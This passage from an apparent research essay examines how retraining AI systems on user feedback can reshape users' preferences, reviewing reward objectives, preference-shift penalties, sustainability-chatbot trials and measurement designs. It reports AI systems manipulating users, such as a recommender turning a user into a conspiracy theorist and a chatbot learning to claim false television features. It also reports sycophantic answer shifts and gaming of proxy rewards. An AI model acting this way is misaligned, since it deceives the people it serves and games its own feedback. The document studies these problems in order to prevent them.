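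Asking people both before and after the change is not enough either, as Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, shows. Imagine someone who values a childless life at 120 and life as a parent at 128. If he adopts a child, he will value parenthood at 12 and childlessness at 8. He prefers parenthood at both times, yet adopting would take him from a life he values highly to one he hardly values at all. Pettigrew therefore proposes weighing the person's present and future values together. With three quarters of the weight on the present, parenthood scores

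0.75 × 128 + 0.25 × 12 = 99

A childless life scores 120, because his values would not change, so the government should not nudge him to adopt.

The same method can justify a nudge that a person currently opposes. If he now values parenthood at 8 and childlessness at 12, but would value parenthood at 128 once he had a child, parenthood scores 38 and childlessness 12. The method could justify a companion app in the same way, if the app made its users love it enough. Pettigrew lets people give less weight to a future self they don't recognise, and none to one whose values they find morally abhorrent. But he admits that many people have never settled on such weights, and a developer could hardly settle them for its users.

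A standard based on **preferences without the system** allows for people changing on their own. If the man would have grown angrier during an election year anyway, a feed that adapted to him would not be at fault for the change. A randomised trial can estimate what a group would have wanted without the system, but nobody can observe this for one user. The standard also counts against the teacher, since the student would still be bored without her. *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* argues that AI systems must neither cause illegitimate changes in values nor prevent legitimate ones. By that argument, a system that kept the student's tastes exactly as they were could also wrong him.

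**Endorsement on reflection** means that people would approve of a change if they knew how it came about and had time to think. The student probably would, but the app's user might have doubts if she learned that the company had trained it to keep her talking. However, it is hard to say what good reflection involves. Pettigrew gives the example of someone who pays £140 a month into a pension and could pay £200. Whether she would approve of a push to pay more depends on whether we treat her relative lack of concern for her future self as a mistake to correct or as one of her values. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, argues that people have no stable ranking of options that such corrections could uncover.

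The system may also have shaped the views people rely on when they reflect on its influence. Colburn discusses the philosopher Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman brought up to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, but on reflection she disapproves of her own disobedience. Her reluctance may be more truly her own than her considered view that she should obey. Someone who has spent years discussing her life with a chatbot could be in a similar position when she reflects on whether it is good for her.

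Whether it is wrong to change what someone wants can depend on **the fairness of the process**. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions. For example, a chatbot persuades a man if it shows him real evidence, but manipulates him if it invents an eyewitness, even if the belief he ends up with is true.

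Openness may not be enough to make a process fair. Some philosophers argue that manipulation can be obvious, as when a companion app says it will be heartbroken if its user logs off. And when researchers warned people that a writing assistant was biased, their views shifted as much as those of people who got no warning. The warning didn't identify which of a person's thoughts came from the assistant. A fair process can also end badly, for instance if the app is honest about everything and its user still loses touch with her friends.

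Of the five standards, only reflection and fair process clearly distinguish the teacher from the outrage feed. They also partly correct each other, because a fair process makes later reflection more trustworthy, and reflection can reveal harm that a fair process failed to prevent. Both require information that ratings don't contain. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that an AI should follow legitimate changes in its users' moral preferences, such as those that come from careful deliberation, and perhaps ignore others. To tell which changes are legitimate, a developer has to know what caused them.

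### Why changing the objective does not solve the problem

A developer might be able to avoid these difficulties by choosing a better training objective. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) examined eight candidates in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They started from a Markov decision process, a standard model of a system that acts step by step. At step t, the system is in situation sₜ and takes an action aₜ, which leads to a new situation. A reward function, R, scores each step, and the system tries to maximise the total.

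Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R_θ, and the system's actions can change θ as well as the situation. The total to maximise is then

the sum over all steps of R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

and the designer has to decide which θ to use at each step.

Their main example is Bob, who at first doesn't want a recommender to show him conspiracy theories and scores being shown one at −100. Seeing one would turn him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further exposure at +100. If the recommender stops, he returns to his original state. Doing nothing scores 0. If each exposure is scored by Bob's preferences at the time, three exposures total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the recommender should convert him. If only his final preferences count, a single exposure already scores +100.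 If only his initial preferences count, the recommender should leave him alone, but if he had started as a conspiracy theorist, it should keep him one.

| Objective | Preferences used to score each step | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's preferences at that step | Rewards changes that make people easier to please |
| Final reward | Those at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
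| Initial reward | Those at the start | Can lock in old preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences beyond that |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those at that step, but the system must not alter how preferences develop | Often permits only doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | Those at that step, looking only one step ahead | Can favour clickbait and makes the system less capable |
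| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Requires the designer to decide what is correct |
| ParetoUD | All those the person could come to have | Often permits only doing nothing |

Several of these resemble existing methods. Training recommenders for long-term engagement is close to using real-time reward. Standard training on human comparisons resembles final reward, because people judge an answer after reading it, by which time it may have flattered or misled them. Regularly updating a reward model doesn't necessarily prevent lock-in, since Bob would ask for more conspiracy theories once he believed them.

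A system that maximises a person's initial preferences may still change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. An assistant that maximised his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would then score each step at −10. The natural shifts reward fails in the same way, because without the assistant Derek would never have tried poetry and would still want to be a poet.

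Planning less far ahead can remove a system's incentive to change what people want, but it can also hide harm. Carroll and colleagues prove, for simple settings with two cognitive states and an irreversible change, that real-time reward favours influence over a long enough period if the person's average reward would be higher after the change. Suppose changing a user's taste loses a chatbot 100 points of approval but gains it 2 points in every later conversation. The gains make up for the loss after 50 conversations, so a system that plans only ten ahead has no incentive to make the change. But with clickbait, a system that plans only a short way ahead counts today's click and misses the later loss of trust.

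The most cautious objective, ParetoUD, allows a policy only if the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing in every cognitive state they could reach. It then rules out any remaining policy that could be improved for one state without making it worse for another. This protects Bob, but it gives every possible version of a person a veto, so the bored student could block the poetry lessons and the conspiracy theorist could block the evidence.

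Carroll and colleagues also point out that the same numbers can describe a change that seems desirable. Suppose the student scores poetry lessons at −100 before he comes to love them and +100 afterwards. Any formula that uses only these scores gives his teacher and Bob's recommender the same rating. Most of us would judge the two differently because of facts the scores leave out, such as whether the person learned something true and whether anyone gave him reasons.

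In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI developers should not treat preferences as basic, whether as a description of what people are like, as evidence of what they value or as the standard for what a system should do. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that if satisfying expressed preferences is the only test, it can't distinguish a system that respects people from one that gets their agreement by shaping what they want. We judge a teacher by whether she taught accurately and let her students disagree, as well as by whether they are satisfied, and we could judge a chatbot the same way. Preferences would still be important evidence, since a developer that ignored them could end up imposing its own idea of a good life.

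The examples by Carroll and colleagues show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail in practice. In these examples, the researchers also assume that the designer knows every possible reward function and how people move between them. Their model cannot directly represent people's preferences about the change itself, such as wanting to enjoy poetry more or never to become dependent on an app. They suggest that adding such preferences might help to identify legitimate influence. People would still have to form these preferences before the system had influenced them too much.

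### Penalising changes in preferences

An earlier proposal was to penalise a system for changing people's preferences. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) suggest estimating, before a company releases a recommender, how it would change its users' preferences. They train a model on records of what a platform showed its users and what those users chose. The model infers each user's preferences and predicts how they would develop under a different recommender.

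They then compare the predicted preferences with two benchmarks that they consider relatively safe. One is the user's initial preferences. The other is the preferences the user would develop if the recommender picked items at random, which they use as a rough substitute for having no recommender. A new recommender is trained to maximise

E(current) + ν₁ × E(initial) + ν₂ × E(random)

where E is how much the chosen items would engage a user with those preferences, and ν₁ and ν₂ set the weight of the two benchmarks. Items that appeal only to someone whom the recommender has already changed score badly on the second and third terms.

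Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, giving all three terms equal weight. They designed the simulation so that a recommender could increase engagement by moving users towards preferences that made their choices more predictable.

| Engagement measured by | Long-term training | Short-term training | Long-term training with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 7.49 | 5.71 | 5.28 |
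| Initial preferences | −0.08 | 1.99 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under random recommendations | −1.09 | 2.01 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 6.33 | 9.69 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-term recommender engaged the users it had changed but offered almost nothing that they would originally have wanted. The penalty largely prevented this but reduced current engagement by about 30%. The higher sum is weak evidence that users were better off, because the researchers trained the penalised recommender to increase it. The more useful finding is that the method also worked when they trained the recommender on their learned model of users instead of the true simulation. In that case, the sum was 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it.

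Real users would be harder to model. The method requires an assumption about how people's preferences lead to their choices. It also treats preferences as whatever explains people's immediate choices, and these preferences may differ from their long-term goals. It is also unclear what the random benchmark would be for a chatbot, since one that gave random answers would be useless. A developer might instead compare its users with people who had not used the chatbot, but the chatbot may influence those people indirectly if they read what its users write.

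A penalty also applies to good changes as well as bad ones. An app that taught people to love poetry would be penalised just as the outrage feed would. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks leave out many harmless changes, and propose treating a large departure from them as a reason to investigate. Someone would still have to find out whether people had changed their minds for reasons they could accept.

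## Using the loop for good ends: sustainability messages

A developer could reward a chatbot when its users save energy or fly less, train the next version on the conversations that worked best, and repeat. Because many people want to cut emissions, and doing so benefits others, this loop might seem to avoid the faults of one that holds users' attention. No known study has followed a sustainability chatbot through repeated retraining. Existing experiments test only how the messages affect people.

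### Correcting beliefs about what helps the climate

People who worry about climate change often misjudge which actions reduce emissions most. Remshard, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI*, tested whether a chatbot could correct this. They recruited 1,201 American adults whom a standard questionnaire classed as "Alarmed" about the climate and randomly assigned them to four groups. One group talked to a version of GPT-4.1 that had a list of actions and their effects, and instructions to recommend only what was feasible for that person, so it was not supposed to suggest a heat pump to someone who didn't own their home. A second group talked to GPT-4.1 without these additions, a third searched the web without AI summaries, and the fourth did neither.

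Everyone then ranked 14 actions by how much each one cuts personal emissions and said how likely they were to take it. The table shows how many places off people's rankings were on average, and how strongly they intended, on a scale from 1 to 5, to take high-impact actions open to them.

| | Climate chatbot | Plain chatbot | Web search | No intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average ranking error (places) | 4.01 | 4.23 | 4.18 | 4.26 |
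| Intention to take high-impact actions | 3.56 | 3.43 | 3.36 | 3.40 |

Random rankings would be off by 4.64 places on average, so even these worried people did only slightly better than chance without help. The climate chatbot improved their rankings a little compared with the plain chatbot (d = 0.20) or no intervention (d = 0.23), but its lead over web search could be due to chance. For intentions, it clearly beat only web search (d = 0.22). Its advantage in intentions over no intervention narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple comparisons, although the abstract describes it as the only condition that raised both knowledge and intentions. Better knowledge did not explain the higher intentions, so the conversation must have motivated people in some other way. Remshard and colleagues did not measure behaviour, partly because people rarely have the chance to take actions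 such as installing a heat pump.

Such effects may also fade. Remshard and colleagues cite two experiments in which people discussed their doubts about climate change with ChatGPT. In one, about 36% of the effect remained after a month, and in the other it had disappeared after two weeks.

It is also unclear whether sustainability messages are more effective when they come from a chatbot. Rodriguez-Sanchez, Sancho-Esper and colleagues, in *Generative AI as a source of information on environmental Problems*, showed 123 Spanish students a text about water scarcity that appeared to come from either ChatGPT or a newspaper. The students' awareness, attitudes and sense of moral obligation rose regardless of the source.

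Real people can also be much harder to persuade than simulated ones. *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans* (Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025) used simulated conversations to choose the most promising ways to promote sustainable behaviour, then tried them on 1,129 Americans. After people talked to a chatbot that did not adapt to them, their support for climate policies rose by about 1.4 points out of 100. It rose by 5.0 points in language models imitating the same people, and by 10.1 points in models playing invented ones. A developer who trained a sustainability chatbot on simulated users would therefore greatly overestimate its effect.

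### A field trial with meter readings

The best evidence that AI messages can change behaviour comes from an experiment in student dormitories in Beijing. In *LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 233 students to three groups. For five weeks, they sent each student a weekly report on their electricity and hot-water use. One group received the report as text, another as an image, and the third as an image with suggestions that a language model wrote for each student based on their profile, recent consumption and earlier exchanges.

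Students who received suggestions used 32.4% less electricity than before the trial, while the text group used 14.1% less and the image group 16.0% less. Their hot-water use fell by 14.1%, compared with 4.3% for the text group, but this difference could be due to chance. The students copied the figures from the university's meter and billing records, and the researchers' checks found few errors. But the researchers had to leave out more than a quarter of the students because of missing or implausible data, and the trial covered one winter at one university.

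The suggestions saved about 20 kWh of electricity per room over the five weeks, while the computing used at most about 0.3 kWh per student. But serving each student cost about $8 and saved about $2 in utilities.

The messages adapted to each student, but Li and colleagues did not retrain the model. If they had, meter readings would have been a better reward than thumbs-ups, because a chatbot can't lower a reading by flattering students. It could still lower one in bad ways, such as by urging students to sit in the cold, or to charge their laptops in the library, which only moves the consumption elsewhere. Li and colleagues prohibited unsafe or unhygienic suggestions, and a researcher reviewed every personalised suggestion before it was sent, which would be difficult with millions of users.

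### Saving energy for a character's sake

In *Care-Based Eco-Feedback Augmented with Generative AI*, Berney, Ouaazki and colleagues (2024) tried an emotional approach. They randomly assigned people in the United States to three versions of an energy-saving app and analysed answers from 420 of them. The plain version asked about habits such as air-drying clothes, displayed the answers as a rising gauge, and gave written tips. The second version added Infi, a cartoon character that looked livelier and happier as the gauge rose. In the third version, users could also chat with Infi, whose replies came from GPT-3.5.

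Average emotional attachment to the app was 3.2 on a seven-point scale for the plain version, 3.9 for the version with a silent character and 4.5 for the one with a talking character. People who were more attached also felt more motivated to save energy, and more motivated people offered to donate more of a possible $20 bonus to an energy-saving charity. Berney and colleagues conclude that attachment increases energy-saving behaviour, but they did not measure anyone's energy use. Three months later, 268 participants answered one question about whether they had adopted energy-saving habits, and those who had felt more motivated reported doing more.

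Only the effect of the app's design on attachment was tested by random assignment. The later steps are correlations, and someone who already wants to save energy may both grow attached to Infi and report stronger intentions. Even if the correlations are causal, the effect shrinks at each step. The published coefficients imply that switching from the plain version to the talking character raises attachment by about 0.77 standard deviations, which in turn raises intentions by 0.47 and donations by 0.12.

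Infi's gauge is also a flawed proxy, because it rises slightly with every message the user sends. Someone who chats all evening with the lights on keeps the gauge high. If a developer trained the chatbot to raise the gauge, it could learn to prolong conversations, and a loop meant to promote sustainability would end up training for engagement.

Attachment to Infi is a doubtful reason to save energy. One participant reported wanting to make Infi smile, which has nothing to do with the climate. People who save energy for Infi's sake may stop when they tire of the app, though the experiment did not test this. However, attachment was more closely linked to motivation among people with less environmental awareness, who often don't respond to ordinary feedback.

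### Green answers that follow the user

A developer who wanted a green chatbot would find that most language models already lean that way. Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026), in *Greener Than Humans*, asked 31 language models to respond to 17 statements from a German government survey. They scored the answers from 0 to 10 on emotional concern about the environment and on beliefs about it. Nineteen models were above the average of the 2,552 Germans surveyed in 2024 on both scores, and only four were below it on both. The gap is modest, as 22 models were within one standard deviation of the German average.

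The gap could also widen without any change in the models. According to the report on that survey, the Umweltbundesamt's *Environmental Awareness Study 2024* (2026), environmental and climate protection has become less important to people in Germany.

Kunkel and colleagues also asked the models how a person should heat, travel and eat. Following the advice would save from under 1 tonne to about 5 tonnes of CO2 equivalent a year, depending on the model. These figures apply only to people who have emissions to cut, since buying an electric car saves nothing for someone who cycles everywhere. The models had to reply with a single number, so they might give different advice in an ordinary conversation.

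The answers changed when the models were given information about the user. Kunkel and colleagues tested this on three models by adding sentences such as "I am the CFO of a large corporation". Across six such professional roles, the two scores together moved by an average distance of 0.74 points for GPT-5.2, 1.63 for Grok 4.1 and 1.93 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the researchers described users as people who considered the ecological crisis or fear of climate change exaggerated, the models expressed less concern, though the beliefs they expressed didn't always shift.

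Kunkel and colleagues interpret these shifts as sycophancy, but some of them may be role-play. GPT-5.2 gave almost the same answers when told "I am a CFO" as when told "You are a CFO", so it may have been answering as the user would rather than tailoring its answers to please them.

Sustainability messages could mainly reach people who already agree with them. Suppose half of a chatbot's users are committed to protecting the climate and half think the danger is exaggerated. The chatbot recommends flying less in 90% of its travel answers to the first group and 10% of its travel answers to the second. The average is 50%, the same as if it made the recommendation in half of its answers to each group, so a developer who tracked only the average would not notice the difference. If both groups give higher ratings to answers that match their views, training on those ratings would widen the difference.

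Rewarding energy savings might not prevent this. In the Beijing trial, the estimated effect of the suggestions was larger among students who already had stronger environmental attitudes, so a system trained to save as much energy as possible could learn to concentrate on such people. This would still have some use, since the rankings in the experiment by Remshard and colleagues show that even alarmed people have a lot to learn about which actions matter, but it would leave sceptics' emissions largely unchanged.

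### Clicks, pledges and tonnes

Most chatbots can't read a user's energy meter, so a developer would probably reward them for something easier to record, such as clicks on a green tip or pledges to follow it. People click and pledge most readily when an action is easy, and easy actions often save little. In *The climate mitigation gap* (2017), Wynes and Nicholas estimate that living without a car saves 2.4 tonnes of CO2 equivalent a year, skipping one return transatlantic flight saves 1.6 tonnes, and replacing household light bulbs saves about 0.1 tonnes a year.

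Suppose a chatbot can suggest either new light bulbs or giving up the car to 1,000 drivers. If 400 of them would pledge to change their bulbs and 30 would pledge to give up their cars, the totals are

light bulbs: 400 × 0.1 = 40 tonnes a year

cars: 30 × 2.4 = 72 tonnes a year

A system rewarded for pledges would learn to suggest changing light bulbs, which gets more than 13 times as many pledges as suggestions about cars but saves only slightly more than half as much. After a few rounds of retraining, it might hardly mention cars.

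The developer could instead weight each pledge by the tonnes it promises to save, which would favour the suggestion to give up cars. But people don't keep every pledge. If 90% of those who promised to buy new bulbs did so, but only half of those who promised to give up their cars did, both suggestions would save 36 tonnes. If fewer than half gave up their cars, the weighted reward would favour the less effective suggestion. To reward actual savings, the developer would have to find out what people did afterwards and what they would have done without the chatbot.

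### Rebound, moral licensing and backlash

A real cut in emissions can still lead to extra emissions elsewhere. Rebound occurs when a saving frees money or makes an activity cheaper, so people consume more. If heating advice saves a woman half a tonne of emissions and enough money for a transatlantic holiday she would not otherwise have taken, her emissions rise by 1.1 tonnes overall. Moral licensing is a psychological version of the same problem. Someone who has done one good thing feels entitled to a lapse, so a person who now cycles to work might eat more steak.

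None of these experiments measured people's total emissions, so they can't rule out either effect, though they do offer some partial checks. The students in Beijing did not make up for their lower electricity use with longer showers, but the chatbot was also encouraging them to save hot water. Licensing would be more likely to appear in something it never mentioned, such as flights. Remshard and colleagues found that talking about personal actions did not reduce people's support for climate policies or their willingness to donate, volunteer or contact politicians. However, they asked straight after the conversation, before participants had done anything that might make them feel entitled to relax.

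A message can also provoke backlash, making people less willing to do what it recommends. Remshard and colleagues report that the personalised chatbot in Doudkin and colleagues' experiment reduced people's intentions to act sustainably and their preference for sustainable products, compared with a fixed text. Infi also annoyed a few users. One found it patronising and sanctimonious, and another objected to being shamed for personal habits while governments and corporations went unchecked. There was no sign of widespread backlash in Beijing, where electricity use rose persistently for 6.5% of the students who received suggestions and 16.3% of those who received the text report.

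Ratings can rise simply because annoyed users leave, so a developer looking for backlash would also have to measure the effect on people who stop using the chatbot.

### Whether harm to others justifies more influence

The standards for judging when a system may change what people want are easiest to apply when the change mainly affects those people. Emissions also harm people who never agreed to them, including some who are not yet born. If a man's flights make floods elsewhere more likely, his contentment with flying does not settle whether anyone may discourage him. This is a reason to accept more influence over his travel than over preferences that mainly affect him, such as his taste in poetry.

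But the harm to others doesn't justify every method. A chatbot that exaggerated the emissions from his flight would still be deceiving him, and if he found out, he would have reason to distrust its accurate figures too. The harm also doesn't show that a chatbot company is the right body to exercise this influence. Voters can't remove a developer the way they can remove a government that raises fuel taxes, and users may not know what its chatbot has been trained to promote.

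Defenders of green messages can reply that leaving out emissions also influences the user's choice. If a user asks how to get from Berlin to Rome, the chatbot has to mention some option first, and an answer that covers only price and time favours cheap, fast options. This is a good argument for including emissions in the answer, but a weaker one for training the chatbot to keep pressing users until they choose the train.

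Someone also has to decide what counts as a green answer. In the survey that Kunkel and colleagues used, a model scores higher for agreeing that everyone should be prepared to accept a lower standard of living for the sake of the environment, and lower for favouring more economic growth even if it harms the environment. People who accept the same climate science can disagree about both. A developer who trained a model to raise this score would be promoting a political position as well as concern for the environment.

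Putting a price on emissions involves a similar choice. Kunkel and colleagues cite an official German estimate that each tonne of CO2 does €300 of damage, while a permit to emit a tonne in the EU cost €73 on average in 2025. A transatlantic return flight that emits 1.6 tonnes would do €480 of damage by the official estimate, but cost about €117 at the permit price. The official estimate depends partly on how heavily one weighs harm in the distant future, which is an ethical question. Most of the models gave prices between €50 and €200, so a chatbot using its own figure would usually understate the harm relative to the official estimate.

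The dispute matters less when users ask for the advice. Participants in the experiment by Remshard and colleagues knew they were there to discuss climate actions, and many real users may want to know how to cut their emissions. It matters more if a jobseeker asks what to wear to an interview and the chatbot has learned to steer her towards second-hand clothes. She can easily ignore the suggestion if the chatbot makes it once and explains why, but the chatbot is making the choice for her if it leaves out a new suit that would have fitted her better.

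### EU rules on green claims

Companies can also use green messages to sell things. If a shop trains its chatbot on sales, the chatbot may learn to call products "green" because the word attracts buyers, whether or not it is accurate. This is a realistic risk, since training on simulated sales made both of El and Zou's models slightly more misleading.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/825* (2024) restricts such claims. According to the European Commission's *Sustainable consumption*, member states had to write the directive into national law by 27 March 2026, and the rules have applied since 27 September 2026. *Are you ready to empower consumers for the green transition* (2026), a guide by the law firm Lewis Silkin, counts 12 newly banned practices. One is calling a product "eco-friendly" or "green" unless its environmental performance is demonstrably excellent, for example because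 it meets EU Ecolabel requirements.

Another law firm's guide, Cooley's *Empowering Consumers for the Green Transition Directive* (2026), explains that sustainability labels and claims about future environmental performance now need third-party verification. Ferry Shipping News' *EU Directive on Empowering Consumers for the Green Transition* notes that the directive also restricts claims that a product is carbon neutral if they rest solely on offsetting, where the seller pays for emission cuts elsewhere.

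The rules cover only what businesses do towards consumers, according to the European Outdoor Group's *EU publishes FAQ on Empowering Consumers for the Green Transition*. If a clothing shop's chatbot tells a customer that a jacket is eco-friendly, the shop would therefore probably have to meet the same standard as if it had printed the claim on the label. A general chatbot that has nothing to sell and advises someone to fly less probably falls outside the rules, even if it gets the emissions wrong.

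The directive regulates claims but not training goals. A developer can remove banned phrases from a shop's chatbot, but the chatbot may still learn to sell as much as possible using true claims. It could recommend a jacket with a genuine Ecolabel to someone who already owns three jackets, when the most sustainable choice would be not to buy it.

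## What developers can measure and change

Developers choose what a chatbot is trained to increase, and they hold most of the data that could show whether it is changing people. A company that already runs A/B tests could make many of the necessary measurements with little extra work. Changing the feedback loop is harder, because every remedy involves deciding whose preferences should count.

### Control groups and surveys

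A/B tests often end after a week or two. A developer can also keep a small random group of users on an older model, or without a feature such as memory, for a year or more. Comparing this group with everyone else would reveal effects that take months to build up.

Short tests can also mislead when a new version makes some people stay and others leave, as *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) argues for recommender systems. Suppose a service gains 100 occasional users and 100 regular users every month. Each month it loses half of its occasional users and 2% of its regulars, so it settles at 200 occasional users and 5,000 regulars. A new version cuts the monthly loss of occasional users to 35% but raises the loss of regulars to 2.5%. After one month the service has 5 more users than it would have had with the old version, so the test looks mildly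 successful, but the total eventually falls from 5,200 to about 4,290.

Keeping some users on an old model to compare them with users of the new one costs money, and those users miss improvements. The developer would still have to give them urgent safety fixes, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. They will also read what other people write with the new model, so the comparison will probably understate the new model's effect.

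The developer would also have to ask both groups the same questions about their wellbeing and opinions every few months. The main difficulty is that people stop answering. If the loneliest users drop out, the measured average for loneliness falls even though nobody feels better. The developer should keep surveying people who stop using the chatbot, and pay them for their time. An independent organisation could hold the answers, since a company that sells advertising could misuse a list of its lonely users.

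### Messages, vulnerable users and training records

To catch changes that surveys miss, a developer could also measure the variety of topics and wording in users' messages. In their simulations of recommenders, Barlacchi and colleagues tracked the variety of each user's choices, the variety of all users' choices combined, how far demand concentrated on a few items, and how similar users were to one another. A developer would need more than one measure, because each user's messages can be varied even when everyone asks about the same ten topics. The developer would also need to compare any fall in variety with the control group, since it can have harmless causes.

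To check how an AI system affects vulnerable users, developers need a way to identify them. Anthropic grades conversations on the potential for disempowerment and on four factors that could worsen it: treating the AI as an authority, attachment to it, dependence on it, and the user's vulnerability, which ranges from a stable life with good support to an acute crisis. A developer could use these grades to check whether a new version harms vulnerable users more than others.

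Automated grading is less reliable when the harm is rare. Anthropic's researchers found that 76 of every 100,000 conversations carried a severe risk of distorting someone's view of reality. A classifier that caught all 76 but wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would produce about 1,075 flags, of which only 7% would be correct. If a new version of the AI system doubled the number of severe cases, the number of flags would rise by only 7%. People would have to check a sample of the flagged conversations, which would reduce users' privacy.

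Developers could also record how far the system may have influenced each piece of training data. For a rating, the record would include which version the user had, how many months they had used the system and whether memory was on. Developers could then train one reward model on newcomers' ratings and another on long-standing users' ratings, and compare their scores on the same answers. If the scores differ, users' tastes may have changed over time, or the people who stayed may have had different tastes from the start. Such records take up little space, but they don't exist for text from the public web, where developers can rarely tell whether an essay's author had help from a chatbot.

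### A trial of the whole loop

These measurements can't separate the effect of retraining from the effect of using a chatbot at all. An ordinary A/B test can't either if both versions learn from the same pool of data, because each then learns partly from the other's users. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (2023) calls this error symbiosis bias and compares three ways to reduce it: assigning whole clusters of users to one version, training each version only on its own users' data, and dividing both the users and the catalogue. All three have drawbacks, but the second would suit a chatbot, which has no catalogue to divide.

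A trial could use a new chatbot that gives personal advice, because people can wait for a new product more easily than they can give up chatbots for a year. Researchers would randomly assign 50,000 volunteers to five groups of 10,000.

| Group | Access to the new chatbot | Ratings used for retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | None | None |
| Frozen model | First version for the whole year | None |
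| Trained on its own users | New version every two months | From the group itself |
| Trained on newcomers | New version every two months | From the reserve |
| Reserve | None, except for one short period of rating | Supplies the newcomers |

The two groups with retraining would each consist of 20 communities of 500 people, and each community would have its own copy of the model. The researchers would retrain every copy five times, each time on 10,000 new comparisons between its latest answers. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, used the same number of comparisons to fine-tune small chatbots. In a community that trains its own copy, each member would make 20 comparisons per round. For each of the other communities, 100 people from the reserve would make 100 comparisons each per round.

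Comparing the frozen model with no chatbot would show the effect of exposure. Comparing the model retrained on newcomers' ratings with the frozen model would show the general effect of retraining, such as better answers. Comparing the two groups with retrained models would show the effect of the loop, because both would have the same retraining schedule and amount of data, but in one group the ratings would come from people the chatbot had had months to influence.

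Under the earlier equations for lists and paragraphs, with the same starting values and drift rate, lists would rise from 60% of the output to 75% after five retrainings on a community's own users. With newcomers, whose preferences haven't moved, they would rise to 71%. Only the four-point difference comes from the change in users' preferences.

The trial needs many copies because two models trained in the same way can differ by chance. If these chance differences made the communities' average attitudes vary by 0.05 standard deviations, the trial could reliably detect a difference of about 0.06 standard deviations between the two groups. The trial would take 200 training runs, which a large developer could afford more easily than a university.

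Participants would answer questions about their attitudes, values, loneliness and contact with other people at the start, before each retraining and at the end. Each time, they would also write a short text without AI and choose the answer they preferred from each of a set of pairs. The pairs would stay the same all year, so that a change in participants' choices would reflect a change in them and not in the chatbot. Participants would repeat these tasks three months after losing access, to show which changes had lasted. Outside judges would score every version's answers to a fixed set of prompts to see how the models had changed.

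A difference between the two groups would not necessarily be bad, because experienced users may have become better at spotting mistakes. The trial might also underestimate the loop's effect, since everyone would still encounter other chatbots and even a short rating period could influence the newcomers. Participants would need to know that their ratings might make the chatbot worse for them, and the researchers would need a rule for stopping the trial if participants' wellbeing declined.

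### Choosing what counts as feedback

A developer can change its training data without waiting for such a trial. The simplest change is to stop treating every sign of use as approval. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) studies people who put up with recommendations they don't really want, and its surveys suggest that this makes them less loyal to a service. In A/B tests on a commercial video platform, using signs of such tolerance as feedback brought more people back. A chatbot developer could similarly mark down an answer if the user has to ask the same question three times. But the video platform judged success by whether people returned, so the tests show that one measure of engagement can correct another, but not whether users were better off.

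A developer can also collect ratings later, after people have seen the results of the advice. Liang and colleagues tested this with simulated customers who each wanted a product with a particular feature. The chatbot could see the features of three products, but the customer had to ask about them. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the feature scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid $1,250 when the cheapest suitable product was $1,000 scored 0.8.

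Liang and colleagues trained a chatbot on customers' ratings. When customers rated it straight after the conversation, training raised their satisfaction, but their average score fell below zero. The chatbot had learned, for example, to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when they didn't. When customers rated it after learning something about what they had bought, both satisfaction and the score rose. Liang and colleagues also report that models trained on these later ratings served real participants better in an online study.

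Another model can simulate the consequences of a chatbot's advice, so the ratings don't have to wait for real ones. Liang and colleagues argue that this works even if the simulation is imperfect. A chatbot can raise a customer's hopes about a television, but its claims don't affect the simulated result, so exaggerating doesn't improve its rating. Simulation is also cheaper than asking people weeks later, when many won't reply and the cause of the outcome may be unclear. For example, a jobseeker may be turned down despite an excellent cover letter.

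Delayed ratings are less useful when the chatbot has changed what people want. The theory behind the method assumes that users' underlying preferences stay the same. A woman who has come to prefer a companion app to her friends may rate it just as highly a month later, after losing touch with them. The developer could ask her to rate the app by what she said she wanted before she started using it, but would then be choosing her earlier preferences over her present ones.

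### Changing the mixture of data

Reference data can keep a model from drifting along with its users' preferences. The developer would have to pay people who rarely use chatbots to write and rate answers, or use text from before chatbots became common. Older text is cheaper but reflects the values of its time, so a chatbot anchored to advice columns from the 1960s would give 1960s advice about marriage. People who rarely use chatbots pose a similar problem, because they may be older or more suspicious of technology than most users.

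Pooling feedback from different audiences limits how far chatbots drift apart politically, but it favours the majority. Suppose 80% of users like short answers and the other 20%, who are new to the subject, need longer ones. A single reward model that ignores who is asking will favour short answers for everyone. The developer could give the smaller group more weight, but would then have to decide which minorities deserve it. Training separate models would serve both groups, but would again let the chatbots drift apart politically.

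Retraining can also settle on a poor kind of answer because the chatbot never tries a better one. Deliberate exploration means sometimes giving an answer that doesn't look best, to learn from the reaction. This can have little effect on ratings. If 1% of answers are exploratory and users rate them half a point lower, the average rating falls by 0.005 points.

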